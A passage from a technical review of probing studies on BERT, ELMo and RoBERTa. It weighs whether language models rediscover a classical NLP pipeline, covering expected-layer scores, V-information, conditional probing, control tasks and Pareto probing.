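The gains add up to 1 and the bottom row adds up to 0.5, so the expected layer is 0.5. The formula counts only layers 1 to 4, and no average of those layers can be below 1. The result can also be too high. Scores of 90, 89, 89, 89 and 91 give an expected layer of 7 in a four-layer model. If the last score equals the score at layer 0, the formula divides by zero.

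The top layer has a particularly large influence. If $S^{(\ell)}$ is the score of the probe that has layers 0 to $\ell$, the formula can take this form:

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \frac{S^{(L)} - S^{(\ell)}}{S^{(L)} - S^{(0)}}$$

Each term is the share of the total improvement that comes after layer $\ell$. The last score, $S^{(L)}$, appears in every term, while a middle layer's score appears in only one, so an accidental drop in the last score changes the result much more than a drop in a middle one.

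In BERT-base, the layers above layer 0 add 8.3 points of F1 for parts of speech and 15.3 for coreference. If BERT-large gains about as much, losing 0.2 points at layer 24 would lower the expected layer from 3.4 to 2.9 for parts of speech and from 9.5 to 9.3 for coreference. The two tasks would still be about six layers apart, but a loss of that size could reverse the order of two tasks that were half a layer apart.

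Researchers disagree about how serious the actual losses are. Tenney and colleagues attribute them to overfitting. Niu, Lu and Penn call them prevalent and substantial in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). They point out that a score that measured only the available information could never fall when a probe gains a layer, so a falling score must also reflect either chance or how well the probe generalises from its training examples. They accept that overfitting may be the cause but consider it hard to separate from what the layers contain.

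Training each probe with several random seeds, as *Derivational Probing* did, reduces the part due to chance. Researchers could also replace each score with the best score up to that layer. In the table above, this would change the last score to 91.5 and raise the expected layer to 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7. But this introduces its own bias, because a score that is high by luck carries over to all later layers.

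### A statistical test of the order

Niu and colleagues object that the 2019 study judged the order by looking at the scores, without a statistical test. They numbered that study's eight tasks in pipeline order and correlated these numbers with several measures for BERT-large. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the points lie on a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no relationship.

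| Measure | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity of the mixing weights | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Concentration of the gains in a few layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |

Concentration here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the gains and a uniform distribution. The negative correlation means performance on tasks later in the pipeline improves more evenly across the layers.

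On Niu and colleagues' own figures, the expected layer passes this test easily because it follows the pipeline order very closely. The centre of gravity, the other score behind the 2019 claim, does not reliably follow that order.

Eight tasks are also too few to conclude much from the weak correlation of 0.319. Its 95% confidence interval, by a standard approximation, runs from about −0.50 to 0.84, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. For the expected layer, the interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.99.

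The weak result also depends on where two tasks, proto-roles and relations, go in the pipeline. Tenney and colleagues leave both out of the five-task sequence they describe. Niu and colleagues list them after coreference and appear to have numbered the tasks in that order, since that numbering reproduces another correlation in their paper. But both tasks have centres of gravity close to 12, about the same as parts of speech, the first task in the order.

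Two tasks like this at the end of the sequence would make the correlation low even if the others were in perfect order. If the first six tasks rose in equal steps from 11.7 to 15.8, and the last two were both at 12, the correlation across all eight would be only 0.15. The correlation of 0.319 is therefore poor evidence against the order of the five tasks in Tenney and colleagues' sequence. It does support the view that some semantic tasks have no clear location, which they had already said about proto-roles and relations.

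Niu and colleagues also doubt that there was ever a single classical pipeline to rediscover. They say that early machine translation researchers wanted each stage to pass on as much ambiguity as possible. In their account, a stricter sequence became common only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and its supporters were soon calling it a convenient abstraction. Any correlation with "the pipeline order" therefore involves some choice about what that order is.

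### Depth or spread

Niu and colleagues argue that depth need not explain the strong correlation for the expected layer. For every task in the 2019 study, the largest gain came in the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came at layer 1. If researchers located each task by its largest gain, those six would tie. The expected layer separates them by how the rest of the improvement is distributed across the layers.

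Two invented tasks in a 24-layer model show how this can produce an order. Both improve most at layer 1, and both get the rest of their improvement in equal amounts from layers 2 to 24, whose average is layer 13. If a share $p$ of the improvement comes at layer 1, the expected layer is

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = p + 13(1-p) = 13 - 12p$$

| | Share at layer 1 | Share at each later layer | Expected layer | Divergence from uniform |
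|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 80% | 0.9% | 3.4 | 2.05 |
| Task B | 29% | 3.1% | 9.5 | 0.35 |

The two invented tasks, A and B, have expected layers of 3.4 and 9.5, about the same as parts of speech and coreference in BERT-large. But neither task has a distinct step at layer 3 or layer 9. Task B has a higher expected layer only because it gets less of its improvement at layer 1.

Niu and colleagues therefore propose a different picture of BERT, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers and the semantic information is more evenly spread. They consider the evidence equally consistent with this picture and with a pipeline, and call the pipeline claim inconclusive at best. Li and Subramani (2025) have since examined the same question for modern language models in *Echoes of BERT*.

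The parallel picture fits proto-roles and relations well, but coreference less well. Niu and colleagues say that the three most semantic tasks, including coreference, cannot be localised. But the coreference probe gave extra weight to the upper layers, which we would not expect if the information were spread evenly across layers.

The correlations don't show whether the order reflects depth or spread. The expected layer follows the pipeline order slightly more closely than concentration does, but a difference between 0.933 and 0.869 means little with eight tasks. The two measures are also linked by arithmetic, because when most of the improvement comes early, spreading it more evenly raises the average layer, as in the invented example. Niu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.879 between how hard the tasks are and how concentrated their gains are, perhaps because a harder task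 leaves more mistakes for the later layers to correct.

Even the peaks at layer 1 are consistent with both a pipeline and parallel processing. If they come from the shortcuts that Tenney and colleagues describe, a pipeline could still process the harder examples in order. Those harder examples could help distinguish the two accounts. In a pipeline, scores on hard coreference examples should improve only after the syntax they depend on is available. If BERT processes the information in parallel, scores on hard examples of every task should begin to improve in the lowest layers. A test would also have to account for the amount of text in each example, which Slobodkin and colleagues consider a separate influence on the expected layer.

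### Whether layer numbers can be averaged

Niu and colleagues object to the expected layer on more basic grounds. They regard layer numbers as ordinal data, like places in a race, which give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. They therefore consider it a statistical fallacy to multiply a gain by its layer number. The same argument would rule out the centre of gravity.

That is open to dispute, because a layer number is also a count of how many times the model has applied self-attention and a feed-forward network, and an average of counts has a clear meaning. The count does not measure how much useful processing each layer does, so a task with an expected layer of 8 does not necessarily need twice as much processing as one with an expected layer of 4. Niu and colleagues also treat ranks as distances. They use correlations that assume neighbouring tasks in the pipeline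 are equally far apart, and they report average layer numbers for their own probe, GridLoc.

They did try an alternative that uses only the order of the layers. Because the 2019 study showed the gains in charts without numerical labels, they ranked the 24 gains for each task by size. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which here is the share of all layer pairs in which the lower layer has the larger gain, minus the share in which the higher layer does. A lower value suggests a deeper task.

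| Task | Kendall's τ | Pairs in which the lower layer gains more |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 | 83% |
| Dependency | 0.493 | 75% |
| Coreference | 0.428 | 71% |
| Constituent | 0.413 | 71% |
| Entity | 0.377 | 69% |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 | 69% |
| Semantic role | 0.333 | 67% |
| Relation | 0.261 | 63% |

The percentages follow from the τ values if no two gains are equal. The τ values correlate with the pipeline order at −0.793 (p = 0.02), so a fairly strong relationship remains even without averaging layer numbers.

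However, some tasks change places. Coreference now looks slightly shallower than constituents and clearly shallower than semantic roles. Among the five tasks in the original sequence, three of the ten pairs are reversed. Much of the correlation comes from the tasks at the two ends, parts of speech and relations. Without them, it weakens to −0.44, which is not statistically significant with six tasks.

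Ranking also has a drawback, which is that it ignores the size of the gains. A layer that adds five points may rank just one place above a layer that adds a twentieth of a point. With 24 layers there are 276 pairs, and in many of them both gains may be close to zero. The new position of coreference is therefore weak evidence that BERT handles coreference early, but it does show that coreference's place at the end of the order depends on the score.

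### Choosing the best single layer

Researchers can avoid mixing and averaging by picking the single layer with the highest accuracy. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) did this for BERT-base on ten tasks about whole sentences in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* They concluded that surface information is at the bottom of the model, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top.

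Niu and colleagues also re-analysed these results. Probes for the two surface tasks, such as predicting a sentence's length, scored highest at layers 3 and 4. Probes for the three syntactic tasks scored highest at layers 6, 7 and 9. Four of the five semantic tasks also had their best layer between 6 and 9, and the fifth had its best at layer 12. Kendall's τ between the best layer and the type of task was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the surface tasks.

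Picking the best layer can also exaggerate tiny differences. Probes' accuracy at predicting the tense of a sentence's main verb varied by no more than 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11, so retraining the probes could easily change which of those layers scores highest.

But the weak correlation depends heavily on how the tasks are grouped. Three of the five semantic tasks test for tense, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is singular or plural. In a footnote, Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that these three are arguably matters of syntax or word form. Moving them to the syntactic group raises τ from 0.269 to about 0.60. That leaves only two semantic tasks, whose best layers are 9 and 12, so the higher figure is not strong evidence for an order either.

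The critics disagree about which kind of score to trust. Fayyaz and colleagues distrust learned weights and prefer to score the predictions of a separate probe for each layer. Niu and colleagues prefer learned weights to scores based on predictions, because they say the weights are not the target of the training and so do not suffer from overfitting. But a probe learns these weights from the same examples as its other parameters, so overfitting can affect them too. The weights also remain sensitive to vector length.

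## The case that location depends on what counts as usable information

The objections so far concern how to score a layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic one in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They use a standard theorem of information theory to argue that every layer of BERT contains the same information about a sentence, so probing cannot find where a property appears. Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the conclusion, because a probe can extract only part of the information in a vector, and that part changes from layer to layer.

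### Why information cannot grow with depth

The entropy $H(T)$ of a label $T$ is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits. Four equally likely labels have an entropy of 2 bits. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the vector $R$ and makes perfect use of it. The difference is the mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The data processing inequality says that no computation on $R$ can increase this quantity. For any function $f$,

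$$I(T; f(R)) \le I(T;R)$$

The reason is that anyone who has $R$ could carry out the computation. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted document. Decrypting it makes its topic much easier to see, but a reader with unlimited computing power could have worked out the topic from the encrypted version, so the two versions have the same mutual information with the topic.

Each layer of BERT is a fixed function of the layer below. If $H^{(\ell)}$ again stands for all the vectors of a sentence at layer $\ell$, then

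$$I(T; H^{(0)}) \ge I(T; H^{(1)}) \ge \dots \ge I(T; H^{(L)})$$

Pimentel and colleagues argue that the information does not decrease either. They assume that BERT never gives the same vector to two tokens from different sentences or positions. The vectors then identify the original sentence, so all the quantities above are equal. In this sense, no property first appears at a later layer, and layer 0 contains as much information about coreference as layer 12.

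This argument concerns the vectors of the whole sentence, but an edge probe receives only one or two spans. For a single token such as "brand", the mutual information between its vector and its part of speech can rise at layer 1, when self-attention first brings in the neighbouring words. Under the same assumption, it cannot rise again, because if the layer 1 vector is unique to its sentence and position, it already identifies the whole sentence.

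Later work supports the assumption for models that, like GPT-2, read from left to right. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different inputs to such a model almost certainly give different vectors at the last token, both before and after training. Their proof does not cover BERT. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no identical pair at any layer they tested.

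Nikolaou and colleagues then reconstructed texts from the vectors of all the tokens at a single layer. For GPT-2 small, they recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens one by one and runs the model to check whether the vectors match. The vectors therefore contain the information, but extracting it takes a search that ordinary probes don't perform.

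### How much BERT added to simple word vectors

Pimentel and colleagues drew a practical conclusion from their argument, which is that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. A probe $q$ gives each possible label a probability. Its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct label, and this can never be lower than the true conditional entropy. Therefore

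$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

and a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and vectors that encode the property.

For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the best. They compared the output vectors of multilingual BERT in eleven languages with two baselines that ignore context: fastText, which has one pretrained vector per word, and a one-hot baseline, which starts with only the word's identity. The gain is the uncertainty left by the baseline minus the uncertainty left by BERT.

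The table shows English and the languages with the largest and smallest gains over fastText. Figures are in bits, and percentages are shares of the label's total entropy.

| Task and language | Entropy of the label | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
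| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Dependency, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Dependency, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

Multilingual BERT improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages for part of speech, but in all eleven for dependency labels. Its gains over the one-hot baseline were larger, ranging from 6.9% to 31.4% for part of speech and from 11.9% to 33.7% for dependency labels. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT does not seem to encode much more syntax than a simple baseline.

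The percentages understate the gains, because any reasonable word vector already removes most of a label's entropy. In English, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty about dependency labels, and BERT removes 55% of that. For part of speech, BERT removes 41% of the uncertainty fastText leaves.

The negative gains could not occur if the experiment measured true mutual information, because under the assumption above, a BERT vector identifies the word and therefore also its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to training data too limited for a probe to learn to recover the word. Their experiment therefore measured what trained probes could extract rather than the total information in the vectors. They acknowledge the problem and recommend that future work define what it means for a property to be easy to extract.

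### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues respond that mutual information is the wrong quantity for probing studies to estimate. They imagine a code that gives every possible sentence its own number. That number has the same mutual information with any linguistic property as BERT's vectors do, but it would be nearly useless for predicting a part of speech. BERT's layers make some properties easier to predict, and mutual information cannot measure that improvement.

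To measure it, they used V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The researcher first chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of probes, such as all linear ones. Each probe $f$ in the family takes a vector $r$ and returns a probability for every label $y$. The V-entropy is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach:

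$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](y)\big]$$

The V-information is the amount by which the vector lowers this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the score of the best probe that receives no vector. The family must allow a probe to ignore its input, for instance by setting its weights to zero, so that an extra input can never make the best probe worse. If the family includes every possible function, V-information equals mutual information and the data processing inequality applies again. With a smaller family, the inequality does not apply, and a computation such as decryption can create usable information.

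An invented example shows how the probe family determines the layer. Suppose a token has two features, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. A property is present when exactly one feature is 1. The lower layer has the vector $(a, b)$, and the upper layer adds a third number that is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ.

| Measure | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
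| V-information, linear probes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| V-information, probes with a large enough hidden layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A linear probe can only add up weighted features, so it cannot give both (0, 1) and (1, 0) a higher score than (0, 0) and (1, 1). At the lower layer, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half. The property therefore first appears at the upper layer with linear probes, but is already present at the lower layer with probes that have a hidden layer. Both findings are correct because the two kinds of probe test for different things.

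Hewitt and colleagues point out that ordinary probing already estimates V-information if researchers score the probe by cross-entropy. Training searches a family of probes for the best one, and researchers use test data to estimate its average score. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat the form of the probe as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. They deliberately do not say which family is correct, so a property's location depends on which family the researcher chooses, and the researcher has to justify that choice on other grounds.

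### Choosing a family of probes

Pimentel later moved towards this position. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) called the 2020 conclusion unintuitive and proposed a measure that depends on how much training data the probe has. As the data grow without limit, this measure approaches V-information if the probe family does not include the true relationship between vectors and labels.

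The following year, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) adopted V-information in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* and proposed a reason for preferring one family of probes. They argued that a probe should have the same form as the part of the model that would use the information. Dependency trees link several tokens, and only self-attention can compare tokens, so the researchers used a probe with exactly the same structure as one attention head (a unit of self-attention) but with newly trained weights.

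They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its dependency tree, and treated this figure as constant across contextual layers. But the amount their probe could extract varied by layer, peaking at 28.0 bits at layer 7 of multilingual BERT. In two related models, it peaked at 27.7 bits at layer 7 of ALBERT and 25.5 bits at layer 9 of RoBERTa. A more restricted probe, which had to use one matrix where an attention head uses two, extracted at most 23 bits.

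The experiment shows how both sides of the 2020 dispute can be right. Mutual information is flat across the layers, while the information that an attention head could use peaks in the middle layers. But the principle does not settle every case, because a feed-forward network also takes each layer's vectors as input, and the scores of a probe built like one might peak at a different layer.

Researchers who change a model's vectors, instead of only reading them, must still choose a family of maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined a method that tests whether a network follows a given algorithm. Researchers map the network's internal vectors to the algorithm's variables, swap parts of those vectors, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions,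 an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In a setting where an earlier study had found the first layer easiest to match, they found that the difference between layers vanished with more powerful maps.

### Conditional probing

Even with a fixed family, the result depends on what the researcher compares a layer with. The usual method is to score one probe on the layer and another on a baseline $B$, often layer 0, and subtract. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing. If $R$ is the layer's vector, it estimates

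$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y)$$

Baselined probing can score a layer too low when the layer gains information from context but loses information about the word itself. Suppose a label has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. The word determines one bit and the context determines the other. Layer 1 contains both bits, while layer 2 contains only the one from context. Baselined probing subtracts the word's bit from each layer's total, so layer 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1 bit and layer 2 scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though layer 2 contains everything that context contributes.

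Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes:

1. Train a probe on the baseline alone. In practice, its input is the baseline vector followed by zeros, so that both probes have inputs of the same size.
2. Train a second probe of the same family on the baseline vector joined end to end with the layer's vector.
3. Subtract the uncertainty left by the second probe from the uncertainty left by the first.

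The result estimates the conditional V-information:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B)$$

In the invented example, a probe given only the baseline is left with 1 bit of uncertainty. A probe given the baseline and either layer is left with none, so both layers score 1 bit. Because the second probe gets the word's contribution from the baseline, a layer no longer scores lower for having dropped that information.

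If probes had unlimited capacity, the two methods would give the same result. Pimentel and colleagues proved in 2020 that the gain in mutual information over a baseline equals the conditional mutual information if the baseline can be computed from the layer's vector. The choice of method matters only because real probes may fail to recover the word from a deep layer. Researchers can also condition on something other than layer 0. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adapts the method by choosing baseline information that suits the scientific question, and adds a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict the property.

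### The experiment on ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether conditioning on layer 0 changes the trend across layers, to answer a question raised in Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work on control tasks. ELMo's first contextual layer had scored better than its second on syntax, and Hewitt and Liang suspected this was because word identity was easier to read from the first.

The experiment used linear probes and five properties: coarse parts of speech (17 tags), finer English part-of-speech tags, dependency labels, named entities, and whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or negative. The dependency probe received only the dependent word's vector, whereas edge probing also supplies the head's. The results for ELMo, in bits, were as follows.

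| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse parts of speech, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. This only partly supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion, because layer 1 still leads, but the remaining lead is close to the measurement error. The conditional sentiment score at layer 1 is 0.01 lower than the baselined one, although in theory it cannot be lower, because the second probe could ignore the baseline.

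RoBERTa gives a clearer picture because it has twelve contextual layers. When the probe's input is a single layer, uncertainty about coarse parts of speech is lowest at layer 4, at 0.117 bits, and rises to 0.161 bits at layer 12. Adding layer 0 to the input lowers those figures to 0.109 and 0.116. Most of the information that seems to be lost in the upper layers was therefore already in layer 0, and the information added by context remains usable almost to the top layer.

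The next table, calculated from Hewitt and colleagues' full results, compares each property's best layer with layer 12.

| Property | Best layer alone | Bits lost by layer 12 | Best layer when joined to layer 0 | Bits lost by layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 4 | 0.044 | 8 | 0.008 |
| Fine part of speech | 4 | 0.050 | 5, 8 and 9 | 0.007 |
| Dependency label | 4 | 0.119 | 4 | 0.089 |
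| Named entity | 4 to 6 | 0.024 | 5 | 0.022 |
| Sentiment | 7 | 0.121 | 7 | 0.112 |

Conditioning removes more than four fifths of the decline for both sets of part-of-speech tags and about a quarter of it for dependency labels. It hardly changes the trend for named entities and sentiment. The effects on accuracy are small. On coarse parts of speech, the single-layer probe falls from 97.6% at layer 4 to 96.9% at layer 12, and the joined probe falls from 97.7% to 97.5%.

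### The lowest step of the pipeline order

These results weaken the claim that part-of-speech information belongs to the lower layers. After conditioning, the best layer for coarse part of speech moves from layer 4 to layer 8, which puts it above dependency labels. The reversal itself means little, because the joined scores for layers 3 to 11 are all within 0.003 bits of one another. Part of speech therefore has no clear best layer, and a study that picks one could place it almost anywhere above layer 2.

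The results cast much less doubt on the claim that part of speech is gained first. At layer 1, the joined probe gets 85% of its largest gain over layer 0 for coarse parts of speech, 81% for dependency labels, 79% for named entities and 3% for sentiment. These percentages, also calculated from the full results, follow the expected order, although the first three are close together. They do not show which higher layer computes a property, since layer 8 may only carry forward what layer 3 computed. Finding that out would require conditioning each layer on the one just below it.

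The scores behind the 2019 claim are also less affected by this problem than single-layer scores. Every cumulative probe that Tenney and colleagues trained included layer 0 in its mix, so it could still use information about the word that the upper layers had lost. This only partly solves the problem, because a scalar mix adds the layers together, whereas conditional probing concatenates them. Conditional probing therefore mainly corrects studies that probe each layer separately, such as those by Peters and colleagues and by Jawahar and colleagues.

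The experiment does not test the upper part of the order, because its five properties do not include constituents, semantic roles or coreference. Sentiment is one of the five, but it is not a step in the pipeline. Conditioning could affect coreference differently, because layer 0 already helps a probe with repeated names but barely helps with pronouns. If upper layers lose information about the names, single-layer probes would underrate those layers on repeated names, and conditioning could also move coreference's best layer upwards. Part of speech might then still come before coreference, even though both remain usable deep into the model.

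## Does the order change with the capacity of the probe?

A probe's capacity can change which layer seems to encode a property best. A high-capacity probe can learn much of the task from its training labels, so it may score almost as well on a poor layer as on a good one. A low-capacity probe detects a property only where the model encodes it in a simple form, which is why the linear probes in the usable-information example missed the property at the lower layer. Either effect could change the pipeline order if it is stronger for some tasks than for others.

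### Control tasks and selectivity

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe can score well by recognising each word and recalling its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure how well a probe can do this. For every distinct word in their corpus, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used it wherever the word appeared, so every "brand" might be tagged as an adverb. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

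They built a second control task for syntax. In the real task, the probe must pick each word's head from all the words in the sentence. In the control task, each distinct word follows one of three rules, again drawn at random: it attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

The following results are for part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's first contextual layer, in per cent.

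| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real tags, but 21.6 points better at memorising random ones. Its small advantage may therefore come from its capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer barely lowers accuracy and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

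Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of linear probes and large neural ones. The neural probes often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probes made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the neural probe detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined the two. If they are right, the probe itself computed the label, so the layer where it scores best would not show where ELMo computes part of speech.

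### Two rankings of ELMo's layers

ELMo's two contextual layers rank in a different order by accuracy than by selectivity. For pairs of words, the bilinear probe in this table is the equivalent of a linear probe, since it compares two vectors through a single matrix.

| Task and probe | Accuracy, layer 1 | Accuracy, layer 2 | Selectivity, layer 1 | Selectivity, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 96.6 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
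| Part of speech, hidden layer | 97.3 | 97.0 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Head of each word, bilinear | 89.7 | 84.5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Head of each word, hidden layer | 92.5 | 89.5 | −1.0 | 1.4 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy in all four rows, and layer 2 has higher selectivity in three of them. Hewitt and Liang write that every probe was more selective on layer 2, but the bilinear probe was slightly less selective on layer 2 than on layer 1.

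Adding capacity to the probe also shrinks the differences in accuracy between layers. Layer 1 leads by 0.6 points for part of speech and 5.2 points for heads with the simpler probes, but by only 0.3 and 3.0 points when the probe has a hidden layer. The neural probe scored 97.1% for part of speech on a version of ELMo with untrained recurrent layers, slightly more than on layer 2 of the trained model. A researcher who looked only at that accuracy might conclude that layer 2 had learned nothing about parts of speech.

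The linear part-of-speech probe is more selective on layer 2 than on layer 1 only because it does worse on the control task. From layer 1 to layer 2, its accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 points on the random tags, from 71.2 to 65.2, so selectivity rises by 5.4 points. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word embeddings, and that this may explain why probes on that layer are more accurate. Later work using conditional probing partly supported this idea.

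Selectivity is better suited to choosing a probe than to ranking layers. A difference in control accuracy between two probes trained on the same layer reflects the probes, but a difference between layers also depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from each layer. Selectivity could therefore rise from one layer to the next just because information about words is lost, even if parts of speech are encoded no better.

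Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that all layers contain the same information. In the same paper, they objected that random tags make the control task trivial and unlike natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for the control task memorises the tag of each training word and guesses the most frequent tag for new words.

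*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity contradicted other evidence. Its probe prompts the language model for the label instead of training a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that the control task relies on the doubtful assumption that any success on random labels is the probe's own work. A language model's vectors already contain the word, which is most of what the control task requires.

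*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses this method, assigning random part-of-speech tags to words as described above. Other studies have adapted it to different shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a vector taken from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when patched in elsewhere. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position. One control task therefore gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. In the layers the study focuses on, all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A control task measures only the shortcut it was designed around, so random word tags cannot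 show whether a coreference probe has learned, for example, to link the mentions that are closest together.

### Accuracy over a range of complexities

Selectivity helps a researcher choose one probe, but two layers may rank differently under simpler and more complex probes. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) recommend reporting results across the whole range of probe complexity. They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible goal alone, because the most accurate probe shows how well engineers can solve the task, and the simplest probe favours vectors that contain little more than the word's identity.

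To demonstrate the second problem, they gave linear probes one-hot vectors, which contain only the word's identity. With the simplest probes, these vectors worked better than BERT's representations for predicting part of speech and dependency labels. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which is easiest to extract from a one-hot vector.

Their method trains many probes and measures each one's accuracy and complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and simpler. The optimal probes form a curve, the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy at each complexity. The area under the curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the curve in one number.

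Here is an invented example with two layers and complexity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Complexity of the probe | Accuracy on layer A | Accuracy on layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 88 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 94 |

Layer A is better for the simplest probe, and layer B is better for the most complex one. Each accuracy counts until the next probe becomes available, so the hypervolume for layer A is

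$$0.3 \cdot 80 + 0.3 \cdot 88 + 0.2 \cdot 90 = 68.4$$

and for layer B it is 63.2. The single number puts layer A ahead and conceals that the curves cross. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise publishing the curves alongside it. The number also depends on where the scale of complexity ends, because extending it to more complex probes would give layer B's advantage more room.

A scale like this requires a measure of complexity. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix, which limits how many independent directions in the vector the probe can use, and the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and measures its overall size. These measures do not carry over directly to other kinds of probe, so to compare different kinds, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could still memorise. Unlike a control task, this shuffling gives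 the same word different labels in different places. In a stricter version, they also shuffled the words so that the structure of real sentences could not help the probe memorise.

Scored by hypervolume, fastText's context-free word vectors appeared to encode more about word form and syntax than BERT did. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a sign that tagging words and labelling given dependencies are too easy to test a model like BERT. When the probe had to find the whole dependency tree instead, they saw a wide gap between BERT and the context-free vectors.

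A simple probe could therefore exaggerate the distance between part-of-speech tagging, the first task in the pipeline order, and coreference, the last. It can label most parts of speech from any layer that makes the word easy to identify, and those layers tend to be low. Low layers don't help with coreference in the same way, because identifying the word "it" does not help a probe determine whether "it" refers to Disney.

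### Description length

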